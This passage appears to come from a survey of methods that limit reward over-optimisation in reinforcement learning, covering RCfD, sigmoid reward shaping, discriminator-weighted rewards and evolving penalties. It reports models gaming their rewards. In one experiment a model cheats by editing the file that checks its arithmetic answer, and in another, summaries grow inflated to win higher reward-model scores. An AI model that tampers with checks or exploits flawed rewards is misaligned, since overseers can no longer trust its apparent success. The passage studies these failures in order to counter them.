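If the critics' estimates range from 1 to 5, an action with a risk of 0.1 gets a value of 4.6, and one with a risk of 0.8 gets 1.8. But if all the critics estimate 5, the value is 5 whatever the risk. Disagreement between critics measures uncertainty about reward, not danger. The method therefore also subtracts a risk penalty from the reward during training and rejects actions whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold. If every action's predicted risk exceeds the threshold, the controller takes the least risky one.

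This threshold can separate the equal-valued actions in the earlier table if it is below 1% and the risk predictions are accurate enough. Learning such predictions requires examples of violations, which careful demonstrations lack.

In a 14-day simulation of insulin control for ten patients, the method kept adults' blood glucose in the target range 82.0% of the time and adolescents' 71.6%, the highest figures in the comparison. In each group, at least one other method led to dangerously low glucose less often, so this method's advantage was a better overall balance rather than the lowest risk. Liu and colleagues' main theoretical bound applies to errors in the values and does not limit how often violations occur.

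### When the reward function is wrong

In the cases so far, the reward measured the task correctly, even if it left out safety. A reward function can also give high scores to bad behaviour, and accurate Q-values would then lead the policy towards that behaviour. Limiting the critic may reduce the incentive, but a policy can still earn more than the limit, as in Kim and Sycara's experiments with teams of agents. A more direct approach is to change the policy's objective.

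Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, do this for language models. Such training commonly uses a reward model, a network that scores text, often in imitation of human preferences. Instead of maximising the score, their method, RCfD, tries to match the score of a human demonstration for the same prompt:

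reward = −(score of the model's answer − score of the demonstration)².

If the demonstration scores 4, an ordinary answer that scores 3.5 gets a reward of −0.25, while an answer that exploits a flaw to score 9 gets −25. Maximising the score directly would favour the second answer. Squaring the difference from the demonstration's score also penalises variation, so answers that match the demonstration's 4 on average, but with a standard deviation of 1, get an average reward of −1.

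Like ILQ's cap, the target discourages real improvement, because an answer that deserves a score of 5 gets −1. Matching the demonstrated score makes sense if the reward model is unreliable above that level and the demonstrations are good enough.

Rita and colleagues first rewarded a language model for writing text that a fixed copy of the model considered probable. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced repetitive text with a higher average score than human writing. RCfD matched the human score to within 1% and produced more natural text than the original model. When they trained a model to write positive film reviews, maximising the score without restriction made the reviews very unnatural. RCfD's reviews were about as natural as those from direct imitation, and more positive.

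Their summarisation experiment shows how a policy can match a score without matching the behaviour. Another language model rated verbosity from 0 to 1.

| Summaries | Reward-model score | Length in tokens | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred demonstrations | 4.14 | 40 | 0.41 |
| Score maximised | 5.64 | 95 | 0.84 |
| Score matched | 4.17 | 138 | 0.87 |
| Score and length matched | 4.23 | 39 | 0.40 |

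Matching only the score produced summaries more than three times as long as the demonstrations. Matching length as well fixed this. Similarly, a policy could match a demonstrated reward while violating a constraint that the reward ignores. Maximising the score did not obviously exploit the reward model, since the judge rated the resulting summaries highly for success, accuracy and naturalness. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that matching controls behaviour than that it prevents exploitation of the reward model.

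Other methods limit the incentive without penalising every improvement. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) subtract a reference answer's score from the score of the model's answer and pass the difference through a sigmoid, a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and flattens at both ends. An answer 3 points above the reference gets a reward of 0.95, and one 6 points above gets 0.998, so the second 3 points add little. The reference answer comes from the model's starting version, so it is easier to obtain than a human demonstration, but it gives no evidence of what standard is acceptable.

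With a small language model, this method's answers beat the starting model's in 70.8% of length-controlled comparisons. Answers from ordinary training on the raw score won only 0.1%. Clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running average also failed completely, possibly because the clipping range rose with the scores. A fixed ceiling helped in a separate test. A limit that depends on the policy's own inflated scores can lose its effect, just as ILQ's limit can rise when an overestimated action helps set it.

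Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, multiply a correctness score by the score of a discriminator trained to recognise demonstrations, so an answer has to both pass the test and resemble demonstrated behaviour. In one experiment, a model could solve an arithmetic problem or cheat by editing the file that checked its answer. Ordinary training on the correctness score led to cheating in more than 96% of cases, even with a penalty for departing from an imitation-trained model. With the discriminator, cheating fell to 1%, and the share of problems solved rose from 20% to 60%.

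The method worked even though 10% of the demonstrations also cheated, possibly because the discriminator responds to how often cheating appears in the demonstrations relative to the model's answers. If the model cheats 90% of the time, an ideal discriminator that sees only whether an answer cheats gives cheating a score of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1 and honest answers a score of 0.9. Cheating briefly increased during training before falling again, which fits this explanation. Damani and colleagues caution that the method will not always prevent exploitation. The discriminator would have little basis for detecting a rare form of cheating that looks like a demonstration.

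A different approach is to search for exploits during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to periodically examine new answers and write penalties for bad behaviour that the reward model seems to favour. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward model's scores, but performance on external tests eventually declined. Adding the penalties allowed longer training and gave better final results. This method does not require a demonstrated score for every prompt, but it can penalise a bad behaviour only after the behaviour has appeared and the language model has recognised it.
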